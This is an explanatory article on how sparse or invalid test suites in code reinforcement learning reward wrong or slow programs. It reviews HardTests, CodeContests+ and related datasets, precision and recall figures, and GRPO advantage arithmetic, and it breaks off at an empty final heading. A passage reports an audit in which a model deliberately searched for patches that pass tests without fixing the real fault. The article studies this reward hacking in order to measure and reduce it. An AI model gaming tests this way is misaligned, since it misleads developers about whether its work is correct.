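# How weak test suites reward wrong programs in code reinforcement learning

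## How a wrong program earns a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making the high-scoring ones more likely. For a language model that writes code, an attempt is a program, and the score usually comes from running it. A computer feeds the program a series of inputs and compares each output with the expected one. If they all match, the program gets the reward. The inputs, the expected outputs and the rules for comparing outputs make up a *test suite*. A test suite is one kind of *verifier*, an automatic check that turns a model's answer into a reward.

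A test suite holds a limited number of inputs, and a program can pass on all of them and still be wrong. Training then rewards it exactly as it would reward a correct program. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) and *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with public collections of programming-contest problems, which developers use for training, and introduced better tests for them. The dataset from *HARDTESTGEN* is called HardTests.

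### Contest problems and their missing tests

A competitive-programming problem is a short written task with exact rules for input and output. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which describes a contest-solving system from DeepMind, includes an example from the contest site Codeforces. Given two strings of up to 100,000 letters, the program must decide whether someone typing the first string could end up with the second by pressing Backspace instead of typing some of the letters. The problem statement gives the input format, the size limits and a few worked examples. A solution may use up to 2 seconds and 256 megabytes of memory.

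Contestants submit their programs to an *online judge*, a server that runs each one on hidden tests and reports whether it passed them all. To pass, a program must give correct answers within a time limit. Even a program with sound logic counts as wrong if its algorithm is too slow for the largest hidden inputs.

Training a model on these problems requires the hidden tests, most of which are unpublished. AtCoder, a Japanese site, used to release its official tests, and a partial archive survives on GitHub. Codeforces shows its tests after a contest ends but cuts off any longer than about 400 characters, which removes the large inputs that expose slow programs. Developers could in principle send every program to the real judge, but He and colleagues, who did this to check their tests, found it far too slow to supply rewards during training.

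Public datasets therefore rely on whatever tests are available. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2021) describes a dataset of 10,000 problems gathered from several sites, along with the tests those sites offered. The evaluation half averages 21 tests per problem, and the paper's totals imply about five per problem for the training half.

CodeContests, the dataset released with AlphaCode, adds tests by mutation. A script changes an existing input by flipping bits, raising or lowering integers, or swapping characters, and keeps the result if 30 correct solutions all give the same output on it. For the TACO dataset, Li, Fu and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write new inputs and also ran 30 verified solutions to get the outputs. They describe a minimum of 200 tests per problem, but also report an average of 51.6 for the training problems.

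### Where the 60% and 46% figures come from

He and colleagues report in their introduction that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong, and that 46% of those that pass the CodeContests tests have the right logic but run too slowly. These figures are often used to describe the state of the two datasets. Both appear to come from a single table in the AlphaCode paper, and the TACO paper credits the 60% figure to AlphaCode.

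That table is based on a small check. Li and colleagues at DeepMind sampled programs from a one-billion-parameter model, up to 10,000 per problem for APPS and up to a million for CodeContests. They then randomly picked 50 problems per dataset from those where at least one program passed, and examined one passing program for each by hand.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs with wrong answers | Accepted programs wrong or too slow |
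|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests before the extra tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The 46% includes the 4% of programs that gave wrong answers, so the remaining 42%, or 21 programs out of 50, were only slow. With samples of 50, the margin of error on the 60% and the 46% is about 14 percentage points either way. The figures are also best treated as historical, because they come from a small 2022 model that made an enormous number of attempts, and the more a weak model guesses, the more likely it is that a program that passes the tests does so by luck.

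The 4% rate in the CodeContests row is for the validation problems, after the AlphaCode team had removed those with thin test coverage. The team did not apply that filter to the 13,328 training problems, which average 79 generated tests each, compared with 190 for the validation problems. The rate for the training problems is therefore probably higher than 4%.

Mutation probably explains why so many slow programs passed 200 tests. Changing a few characters in a short input leaves it short, and a slow program can still finish in time on a short input.

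### A slow program that random tests accept

Larger inputs are not always enough to fix a weak test suite. An example in the appendix of He and colleagues is the AtCoder problem ABC139C, which describes a row of up to 100,000 squares of varying heights. A walker starts on any square and may keep stepping right as long as the next square is no higher than the current one. The task is to find the largest number of steps the walker can take. A program can solve this in one pass along the row by counting steps, resetting the count to zero whenever the next square is higher, and remembering the highest count.

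A 14-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen family wrote a cruder program that starts at each square in turn and moves right until it has to stop. Its answers are always correct, but its running time depends on the heights.

When the heights are random, the walks are very short. From each starting square, the program always makes one comparison. It makes a second only if the first step was allowed, which has a chance of 1/2, and a third only if the first three heights are in falling order, which has a chance of 1/6. The average per starting square is 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + … = e − 1, or about 1.7. A full row of 100,000 squares therefore takes roughly 170,000 comparisons, which a modern computer can do very quickly. When the heights fall steadily from left to right, every walk continues to the end of the row. The program then needs 100,000 × 99,999 / 2 comparisons, about 5 billion, and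 runs out of time.

This program fails AtCoder's official tests but passes TACO's, because TACO's inputs are small. It also passes on the random inputs that He and colleagues generated, although those go up to full size. Only a specially built input, a falling row of 100,000 squares, made it fail. The same batch of special inputs included a rising row and an alternating one, on which the program needs only about 100,000 and 150,000 comparisons, respectively.

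In another example, ABC117C, the task is to compute a sum over all pairs from a list of up to 200,000 numbers. For a list of the maximum length, the model's double loop does about 20 billion multiplications regardless of the values, so any large random input will show that it is too slow.

Wrong programs can also pass when the inputs that reveal their errors are rare. In another problem that He and colleagues discuss, the program must decide whether a whole number from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. The rule "yes if it is even, otherwise no" fails only for 2. A test suite of 20 numbers drawn at random omits 2 about 82% of the time.

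### Four verdicts, and a precision that moves with the model

Set against the truth, a test suite's verdict on a program can come out in four ways:

| | Tests accept | Tests reject |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | true positive | false negative |
| Wrong or too slow program | false positive | true negative |

False negatives, where tests reject a correct program, are easy to produce. One AtCoder problem asks for a quotient to within 0.001, but TACO's tests for it reject a correct program because they compare the digits as text.

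The *true positive rate* (TPR), or recall, is the share of correct programs that the tests accept. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of incorrect programs that they reject, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is 1 − TNR. *Precision* is the share of accepted programs that are correct. Wang and colleagues report TPR and TNR, while He and colleagues report precision and recall, so their results are not directly comparable.

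The choice matters because precision depends on who wrote the programs. If p is the share of correct programs among those submitted, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

If half of 1,000 programs are correct, a test suite with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.10 accepts 475 correct programs and 50 wrong ones, for a precision of 90%. If only 5% are correct, the same suite accepts about 48 correct programs and 95 wrong ones, and its precision drops to 33%.

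The precision of real suites also varies widely with the model that wrote the programs, so a precision figure means little without the model's name. On the hardest problems that He and colleagues used, TACO's tests had a precision of 17.8% for programs from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 34.1% for the 14-billion version and 63.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The share of correct programs probably doesn't fully explain these differences, since models also make different mistakes. Of the three models' wrong programs, 30.0% failed by running out of time, compared with 14.9% of the wrong programs written by people, and small tests are bad at catching slow programs.

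In the APPS paper, Hendrycks and colleagues worried about problems with only two tests, especially those where the answer is just YES or NO. They checked by hand every such problem that GPT-Neo, an early open model, had passed. There were 12, and on 8 of them the program was wrong. They divided those 8 by the 886 problems the model had not really solved, reported a false positive rate below 1%, and concluded that the noise was small. That calculation is sound, but reinforcement learning rewards only accepted programs. Only 4 of the 12 accepted programs were correct, a precision of 33%, so two thirds of the rewards would have gone to wrong programs.

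AlphaCode's table has the opposite labelling problem, because its "false positive rate" is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, or one minus precision. If slow programs count as wrong, the table's figures give a precision of 30% for APPS and 54% for CodeContests.

### From verdict to reward

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for this style of training. Earlier methods scored answers with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict human ratings. RLVR replaces the reward model with a fixed check, such as a test suite.

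Many RLVR projects use an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO works on one problem at a time. The current model writes a group of programs, and the verifier gives each a reward, say 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each program:

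advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce each token (a word or symbol) of that program in future, and a negative advantage makes it less likely to. The further the advantage is from zero, the more these probabilities change, up to a cap on each update.

Suppose the model writes eight programs. Two are correct. Two are wrong but slip past the weak tests. The other four are wrong, and any tests would reject them. With the standard deviation computed as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), the advantages are:

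| Programs | Advantage with weak tests | Advantage with perfect tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2 wrong, accepted by the weak tests | +1 | −0.58 |
| 4 wrong, rejected | −1 | −0.58 |

Four programs pass the weak tests, so the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Only two would pass perfect tests, giving an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The weak tests raise the two wrong programs' advantage from −0.58 to +1, so training reinforces them as strongly as the correct programs instead of mildly discouraging them. The correct programs' advantage falls from +1.73 to +1 because passing is less unusual in the group. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0, as Wang and colleagues do, doesn't change these advantages, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

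Weak tests do more harm when the problem is too hard for the model. Suppose all eight programs are wrong and the tests accept one. The average reward is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.331, and the accepted program receives an advantage of +2.65, more than any correct program got in the example above. Perfect tests would give all eight a reward of 0, so every advantage would be zero and the model would rightly learn nothing from the group. The advantage is so large because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages in groups where nearly every program fails or nearly every program passes. Correct programs are also scarce on hard problems and precision is low, so the largest undeserved advantages tend to occur where mistakes are most common. These mistakes don't cancel out over time, because a suite that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time the model writes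 it, as Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.

Weak tests also occur outside programming contests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model search for patches that pass a task's tests without repairing the reported fault in real software. Of 49 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 22.4% accepted a patch that behaved differently from the real fix. The audit's first version reported 28.6%, but on three of those tasks the only "wrong" patches that passed turned out to be the real fix. A stronger attacker raised the rate from 22.4% to 57.8%. In R2E-Gym, a training set of the same kind, 2 to 4 of 16 usable tasks accepted a wrong patch. These rates count tasks where a deliberate attacker can get a wrong patch past the tests, so they are not comparable with precision. Rajan also checked 873 recorded solutions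 from the training data of an existing coding model, which gives a figure closer to precision. All 873 had passed their tests, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes.

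## How stronger tests are made and how accurate they are

One way to get more tests is to ask a language model for them. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) showed 19 models one faulty program at a time and asked each for an input that would make it fail. The best model, Qwen3-32B, found one for 43.8% of the programs. Two experienced contestants found one for 93.3% on a sample of 20 problems. Qwen3-32B exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that exceeded the time limit. Exposing a slow program often takes a very large input, and a model can't easily generate a list of 100,000 numbers directly.

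He and colleagues and Wang and colleagues get around this by having the model write a program that prints the input.

### Generating the inputs

For HardTests, the model GPT-4o first writes ten short inputs based on the examples in the problem statement. It then writes a function that returns a random input within the problem's limits, and the pipeline runs that function 20 times.

Random inputs are a poor test when almost all of them have the same answer. Codeforces problem 1141A gives two numbers, n and m, up to 500 million. The program must turn n into m by multiplying by 2 and 3, and print the number of steps, or −1 if this is impossible. It is impossible for nearly every random pair, so a program that always prints −1 would pass. In such cases the model writes a separate function for each category of answer, and the pipeline runs each one ten times. For 1141A, one function multiplies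 n by a random series of 2s and 3s to get a reachable m, and the other picks an m that isn't a multiple of n.

Finally, the model describes some flawed solutions and writes functions that generate inputs to defeat them. For 1141A, it described a program that tries every sequence of multiplications. That program is fast when m is only a few times larger than n, as it usually is in random pairs, so the function picks n between 1 and 5 and m above 400 million. HardTests calls these *hacking* inputs, after the Codeforces practice of breaking other contestants' programs. The falling row of squares that exposed the slow program for ABC139C was one of them. HardTests averages 39 tests per problem, at a cost of about $0.23 per problem in OpenAI fees.

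CodeContests+ uses a *generator agent*, a model that can revise its work after feedback. For each problem, the agent writes one generator program and about 20 commands that run it with different settings. For a problem about buildings in a garden, one command produces a 10-by-20 grid with buildings in the corners and another produces a single row. Running a command again with a new random seed gives a new input. Wang and colleagues released five versions of the dataset, from 1x, which runs each command once and averages 25 tests per problem, to 5x, which averages 98.

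### Valid inputs and correct outputs

Contest problems set conditions on their inputs, for example that a graph contains no cycles. If a test input breaks these conditions, a correct program may crash or print nonsense, and the test suite then rejects the program. Both pipelines therefore have a model write an *input validator*, a program that checks each input against the problem's conditions.

HardTests discards inputs that its validator rejects. In CodeContests+, the validator reports which condition an input broke and, where possible, on which line, and the generator agent revises its program until every input passes. Wang and colleagues also run the validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement. If the validator rejects those samples, a second agent repairs it. This catches many validators that are too strict, but they have no automatic way to catch one that overlooks a condition.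 The HardTests instructions allow a validator to skip conditions that would take too long to check.

The expected outputs come from *oracle programs*, human-written solutions believed to be correct. He and colleagues run up to eight per problem, starting with those from the most reliable sources. They keep the tests only if two of the programs give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs. This protects against a single bad oracle program, but not against two that share a mistake.

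He and colleagues tried to generate tests for 32,500 problems and succeeded for 26,600, or 81.9%. For 6.6% of the problems, all the supposed oracle programs were wrong. For 5.9%, the agreement rule left no outputs, and for 3.7% the pipeline produced no valid inputs.

Where no human solution exists, developers can have several model-written programs vote on each expected output. *X-Coder* (2026) tried this on 500 problems from a verified part of TACO, with 20 tests each. A vote among eight programs gave the wrong output 5.27% of the time. One wrong expected output makes a suite reject every correct program. If the errors were independent, about two thirds of the 20-test suites would contain at least one. The errors probably cluster on hard problems, which would lower that share.

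### Problems with several right answers

Codeforces problem 1096A gives a range, say 1 to 10, and asks for two different numbers in it, one of which divides the other. "1 2" and "3 9" are both correct, but a test suite that compares output as text accepts only the pair that the oracle program printed.

The remedy is an *output checker*, a program that judges whether an output meets the problem's requirements. In HardTests, 25.4% of problems need a special one, which fits Wang and colleagues' estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have several valid answers. Their *checker agent* first decides whether a problem has several valid answers. If it does, the agent writes a new checker, which must then accept the sample output in the problem statement. Otherwise, the agent picks a ready-made checker, such as one that allows a small error in decimals.

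### How accurate HardTests is

He and colleagues measured their tests on 1,253 problems, 653 from AtCoder and 600 from Codeforces. Three models wrote ten programs for each problem. They also took ten human submissions for each of another 800 Codeforces problems. The true verdicts came from AtCoder's archived official tests and from the Codeforces judge.

| Programs judged | TACO: precision / recall | CodeContests: precision / recall | HardTests: precision / recall |
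|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest problems | 17.8% / 90.0% | 10.8% / 100% | 55.9% / 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, average | 61.0% / 79.0% | 51.6% / 86.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, average | 70.2% / 78.9% | 61.8% / 89.6% | 81.5% / 95.4% |
| GPT-4o, average | 87.8% / 75.4% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| Human submissions, average | 81.5% / 80.8% | 77.9% / 86.3% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

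The averages give equal weight to four difficulty levels. In the top row, TACO accepts 4.6 wrong programs for every correct one, CodeContests 8.3 and HardTests 0.8. However, that row is based on few correct programs. The percentages for its AtCoder half are consistent with only 15, in which case TACO would have accepted 13 of them and 37 wrong programs, and HardTests 14 of them and 10 wrong programs.

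On human submissions, HardTests has higher recall than TACO but slightly lower average precision. Together, precision and recall imply that for every 100 correct human programs submitted, TACO accepts about 81 of them plus 18 wrong programs, while HardTests accepts about 93 plus 25 wrong ones. HardTests accepts more wrong human programs than TACO at all four difficulty levels. He and colleagues attribute HardTests' larger gains on model-written programs to the higher share of slow programs among them.

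Uneven sampling may skew the Codeforces precision and recall figures for model-written programs. He et al. submitted 5% of the programs on which the three datasets agreed and 50% of those on which they conflicted, then calculated both figures from the combined results. They mention no correction for the different sampling rates. Without one, the disputed programs are overrepresented tenfold relative to the others.

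Suppose a suite accepts 1,000 undisputed programs, 950 of them correct, and 100 disputed ones, 30 of them correct. Its true precision is 89%. Precision measured on a sample of 5% of the first group and 50% of the second would be about 63%.

The AtCoder results don't have this problem, because He and colleagues could run every program on the official tests. For the 7B model, average precision on AtCoder is 71.1% with TACO and 85.2% with HardTests, compared with 50.4% and 69.8% on Codeforces. HardTests has higher precision on both sites, so the sampling doesn't explain its advantage, but the exact Codeforces figures are less reliable.

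With only the inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, the 7B model's average precision across Codeforces and AtCoder is 42.4%, which is worse than TACO's. Adding the random and balanced inputs raises it to 64.7%, and adding the hacking inputs raises it to 79.2%. Nearly all of that last gain comes from Codeforces, where hacking inputs add 18 points, compared with less than 4 on AtCoder.

Using a better model to write the tests can also improve precision. He et al. repeated the process on 500 AtCoder problems with three newer models. On the hardest problems, precision was 84.2% with GPT-4o's tests, 87.1% with Kimi-K2's and 93.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet's, while recall stayed between 96% and 99%. Qwen3-Coder's tests did worse than GPT-4o's, with a precision of 76.8%. Adding more tests may also help. Removing 60% of the tests at random lowered precision by 5.9 points for HardTests, but by only 0.6 points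 for the official AtCoder tests.

### The larger defect in CodeContests

Wang and colleagues tested the old and new suites on 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs per problem. For each problem, they calculated the share of correct programs that passed (the true positive rate, or TPR) and the share of incorrect programs that failed (the true negative rate, or TNR).

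By this measurement, false negatives (correct programs that fail) were a larger defect in the original CodeContests than false positives (wrong programs that pass), which are the usual worry. On more than 4,000 problems, about 40% of the total, its tests accepted at most a tenth of the correct programs. They also rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones, but only because they rejected nearly everything. A model training on such a problem would rarely earn a reward, even for correct programs.

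Wang and colleagues found two main flaws in CodeContests. It has no output checkers for problems with several right answers, and many of its tests are invalid. When they ran their validators on its 1.18 million generated tests, only 67.1% passed. The mutation script changes characters at random, which can easily break a problem's conditions.

Wang and colleagues counted the problems on which both TPR and TNR were at least 0.9. The 1x version of CodeContests+ used a quarter as many tests as the original but had over 80% more of these problems. The 5x version had almost twice as many of them as the original.

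### A recheck with 11 million solutions

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, used known solutions to improve the tests. They started from the CodeContests+ generators, ran the resulting tests on correct and incorrect programs, and showed GPT-5 which programs the tests misjudged. GPT-5 then edited the generator and its commands. They repeated this up to three times, stopping early if the tests accepted at least 95% of correct programs (TPR) and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones (TNR). They then evaluated the final tests and the older suites on about 11 million solutions.

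| Test suite | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| CodeContests+ 1x | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| CodeContests+ 5x | 83.8% | 89.4% |
| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests-O before feedback | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| CodeContests-O after three rounds | 89.4% | 90.9% |

In Cai and colleagues' results, CodeContests+ beats the original only on TNR. Its TPR is about the same, and slightly lower in the 5x version, although Wang and colleagues reported TPR as its main improvement. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. If the tests for over 4,000 of 10,166 problems accept at most a tenth of correct programs, the average TPR across problems can't be above about 65%, yet Cai and colleagues found 85.2%.

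Part of the gap may come from how they prepared the data. They removed every supposedly correct solution that failed a problem's public tests, which could exclude many of the programs that CodeContests rejects. They also found that adding output checkers to the datasets raised TPR and slightly lowered TNR. If the 85.2% was measured with a checker, they had already repaired one of the original dataset's two defects.

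The table also shows the limits of adding more tests of the same kind. Going from 1x to 5x raises TNR by 3.3 points but lowers TPR by 1.8, because a correct program must pass every test and each extra test could wrongly reject it. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes the CodeContests+ tests as too similar to one another and replaces them with a more varied set of about 200 per problem.

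The TPR of 68.1% for HardTests is far below the averages of 92% to 96% that He and colleagues measured. Invalid inputs, wrong expected outputs, missing checkers and tight time limits are more likely causes than the excessive focus on edge cases that Cai and colleagues suggest, because a valid edge case can't make a correct program give a wrong answer. He and colleagues describe one correct program that failed on their own large inputs because the time limit was too tight for the machine running it.

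The scores for CodeContests-O itself are probably somewhat flattering, because the solutions used to score the final tests include those that guided the revisions.

### Hacking the programs that got through

In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found about 6,000 programs in CodeContests+ whose verdicts conflicted with their official labels. They first repaired the validators and checkers, using a model to generate examples designed to make them give wrong results, with human intervention in fewer than 5% of cases. The researchers found faults of the kind that Wang and colleagues couldn't catch automatically. One validator allowed about 2 million friendships in a problem with a limit of 100,000, so a correct program could run out of time. Another rejected a legal value of zero.

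A model then studied each wrongly accepted program, ran small experiments on it and wrote inputs to make it fail. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded on 64.8% of the programs it targeted with its reasoning mode on, and 23.8% with it off.

Shi and colleagues compared test suites on 2,000 problems, half with a single right answer and half needing a special checker. They first removed invalid tests from every suite and used their repaired checkers throughout.

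| Test suite | Valid tests before removal | Single answer: TPR / TNR | Special checker: TPR / TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 99.0% / 76.3% | 84.7% / 77.7% |
| TACO | 81.8% | 96.5% / 83.7% | 82.7% / 85.5% |
| HardTests | 97.3% | 98.3% / 79.3% | 86.6% / 75.4% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 96.0% / 85.7% | 96.6% / 84.0% |
| CodeContests+ with hacking inputs | 100% | 95.9% / 96.3% | 96.4% / 96.1% |

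The 71.4% for CodeContests is close to the 67.1% that Wang and colleagues found. With the invalid tests removed, the old suite accepts nearly every correct program on single-answer problems (a TPR of 99.0%), which supports their diagnosis. It still has the more familiar weakness of accepting wrong programs, with a TNR of 76.3%. HardTests rejects fewer wrong human programs than TACO does, as it did in He and colleagues' own data. Its TPR of 98.3% on single-answer problems suggests that its hard inputs didn't cause the 68.1% in the previous table.

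Adding the hacking inputs to CodeContests+ raised TNR (the share of wrong programs rejected) by 10.6 points on single-answer problems and by 12.0 on the others. TPR (the share of correct programs accepted) fell by about 0.2 points on both. Because the model wrote these inputs to break particular programs that the suite had wrongly accepted, some rise in TNR was inevitable, and the gain may be smaller on programs the model has never seen.

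Shi and colleagues interpret a lower TPR as a sign that the new tests expose bugs the official ones missed. Wang and colleagues found such a bug in a program for Codeforces problem 392D. The program passes every official test but prints 2 instead of 3 on one of their inputs. However, an overly strict checker or time limit would also lower TPR, and only examining the newly rejected programs could distinguish these causes.

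## What better tests changed in training

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, twice with GRPO on the same 5,000 or so problems, using TACO's tests for the reward in one run and HardTests in the other. They compared the two trained models on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. *Pass@1* is the chance that one program from the model solves a problem, and *pass@10* is the chance that at least one of ten does.

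| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Problems solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% | 59 of 105 |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% | 60 of 105 |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% | 68 of 105 |

The HardTests model leads the TACO model by 2.5 points on pass@1, or between two and three problems, and by eight problems on pass@10. It leads the untrained model by one problem on pass@1. He and colleagues conclude that TACO's tests hurt the model, but training with them lowered pass@1 by less than two problems and raised pass@10 by one.

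They report no repeated training runs and no confidence intervals. The significance of the eight-problem difference depends on how many problems each model solved that the other missed. If the HardTests model solved eight that the TACO model missed and the reverse never happened, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If the counts were 14 and 6, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. Neither figure accounts for random variation between training runs, and measuring that would require more runs.

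He and colleagues also tried *rejection sampling*, in which a model generates several answers, tests sort them, and the model then learns to imitate the ones the researchers keep. They had Qwen3-4B generate five answers per problem and chose 4,989 problems on which HardTests accepted at least one answer and rejected at least one. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model, each on one answer per problem.

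| Answers used for fine-tuning | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Accepted | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Picked at random | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Rejected | 34.0% | 54.9% |

Fine-tuning lowered pass@1 even when the model trained on answers that had passed the tests, and 20 epochs on the same 5,000 answers may have been too many. Accepted answers lowered it less than the others did, which suggests that sorting by correctness helps. But the model trained on the random mix, which includes some correct answers, scored 1.25 points below the one trained only on failed answers. Correct answers are unlikely to make a training set worse, so this gap is probably noise. It is larger than the 0.9 points that reinforcement learning with HardTests added to pass@1. The fine-tuning experiment also didn't use TACO's tests, so it can't show that better tests sort answers well enough to make a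 difference.

### Repairing two kinds of error at once

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on examples of reasoning, then trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using either the original CodeContests tests or those of CodeContests+. On LiveCodeBench, the new tests raised pass@1 from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. Each score averages 15 answers per problem, which reduces random variation from sampling, but there are no repeated runs here either to account for variation in training.

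It is unclear whether both runs used the same problems. Wang and colleagues write in one place that the two sets were identical. Elsewhere they say they compared the original CodeContests with a version of CodeContests+ filtered to problems with a TPR and TNR of at least 0.9. Both statements can be true only if they also filtered the original dataset to the same problems.

If they didn't, the control run probably included many of the 4,000 or more problems whose old tests reject nearly every correct program. The model could learn almost nothing from those problems, so part of the gain would come from a better choice of problems.

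Even with identical problems, the improvement could not be attributed to fewer false positives alone, because the new tests also accept more correct programs. Suppose a model writes eight programs, four of them correct, and the tests wrongly reject two of those four. The two accepted programs get an advantage of +1.73. The two wrongly rejected programs get −0.58, the same as the four incorrect ones, so training discourages correct solutions. Accurate tests would give all four correct programs +1. The HardTests run has the same problem, since TACO's tests had both lower precision and lower recall than HardTests on model-written programs.

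Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on six versions of the data. The table shows the LiveCodeBench results alongside the TPR and TNR they measured for each suite.

| Tests used for the reward | TPR | TNR | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 25.1% |
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% | 27.1% |
| CodeContests+ 1x | 85.7% | 86.0% | 26.5% |
| CodeContests+ 3x | 85.1% | 88.8% | 29.2% |
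| CodeContests+ 5x | 83.8% | 89.4% | 29.6% |
| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% | 26.5% |
| CodeContests-O | 89.4% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

The paper's headline improvement of 9.52% from CodeContests-O is the gain in percentage points over the starting model, which had been trained on worked Codeforces solutions but not with reinforcement learning. Training with the original CodeContests tests gained 2.05 points over the same model, so the new dataset added 7.47. Most of that extra gain comes from medium problems, where pass@1 rose from 13.6% to 26.6%.

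The three versions of CodeContests+ make the cleanest comparison in the table because they have the same problems and input generators and differ only in the number of tests. Going from 1x to 5x raised pass@1 by 3.1 points even though the larger suite rejects more correct programs, which supports the view that catching wrong programs helps. HardTests catches about as many wrong programs as 5x but rejects far more correct ones. Its low score suggests that rejecting correct programs hurts training, though its problems are also different. Neither effect explains why the model trained with CodeContests+ 1x did slightly worse than the one trained with the original CodeContests, since 1x is more accurate on both measures. With a single score for each dataset, differences of this size are hard to interpret.

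Shi and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of false positives, because their hacking inputs barely changed the true positive rate of CodeContests+. They trained Qwen3-4B with DAPO on the improved dataset and tested it on 287 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench. They report a higher pass@5 than with standard data at every difficulty level. Their dataset also has repaired validators and checkers, so this comparison too may reflect fewer false negatives.

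### A controlled experiment on short tasks

In an audit of coding environments, Rajan noted that nobody had trained on repaired and unrepaired versions of the same tasks with the same amount of computing. Zhang ran this experiment in July 2026 and *preregistered* it, fixing in advance the main analysis and the size of loss that would count as meaningful, 1.5 percentage points.

The tasks come from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 generated tests per task. One group of runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests, and the other rewarded it for passing the extra tests instead. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks, the 400 steps of GRPO and the five random seeds. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B this way, and analyzed the first in the most depth.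 Zhang then used the extra tests to score both groups on 292 tasks outside the training set, 128 from MBPP and 164 from a similar benchmark, HumanEval+.

The Qwen model scored 0.20 points higher when trained with the extra tests than with the original tests. The upper bound on this difference, at 95% confidence, was 0.75 points, half the preregistered threshold. During training, however, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward, so anyone judging the model by its reward would have overestimated its ability.

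However, training raised scores in both groups by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment rules out a large loss in absolute terms, but weak tests could still have substantially reduced the gain from training.

The upper bound was also below 1.5 points for the other two models. On the MBPP tasks alone, the results for Llama were too uncertain to rule out a 1.5-point loss.

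### What the false positives were

About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the extra tests. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these for the Qwen model and judged 47.6% truly wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The programs judged wrong make up about 7% of all rewarded programs. The 47.6% estimate began at 68.8% and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. The share judged wrong was 45.4% for the DeepSeek model and 62.8% for Llama, whose programs Zhang checked less thoroughly.

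In one task, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The expected outputs for the extra tests came from a reference solution with a bug, which returns 0 for "Aaa" when the answer is 1. Of the 102 extra tests for this task, 48 have wrong expected outputs, so every correct program fails. Another task is defined only for whole numbers, but three of its extra inputs are decimals that crash correct programs. Rewards based on the extra tests were therefore sometimes wrong too, which may have cancelled some of the benefit of catching wrong programs.

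Zhang could predict before training which tasks would produce more false positives. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Across 216 tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training (1 would mean both shares ranked the tasks in the same order). The correlation was 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for Llama. On the 77 training tasks that this check flagged for the Qwen model, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives, although some of those repairs would be to the extra tests.

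After seeing the results, Zhang also looked for damage on the 47 held-out MBPP tasks with weak original tests. The Qwen model did 1.6 points better on these tasks after training with the extra tests, and there was practically no difference on the other 81. But five tasks account for 60% of that gap, and the DeepSeek model did 1.4 points worse with the extra tests.

### Errors the model already made

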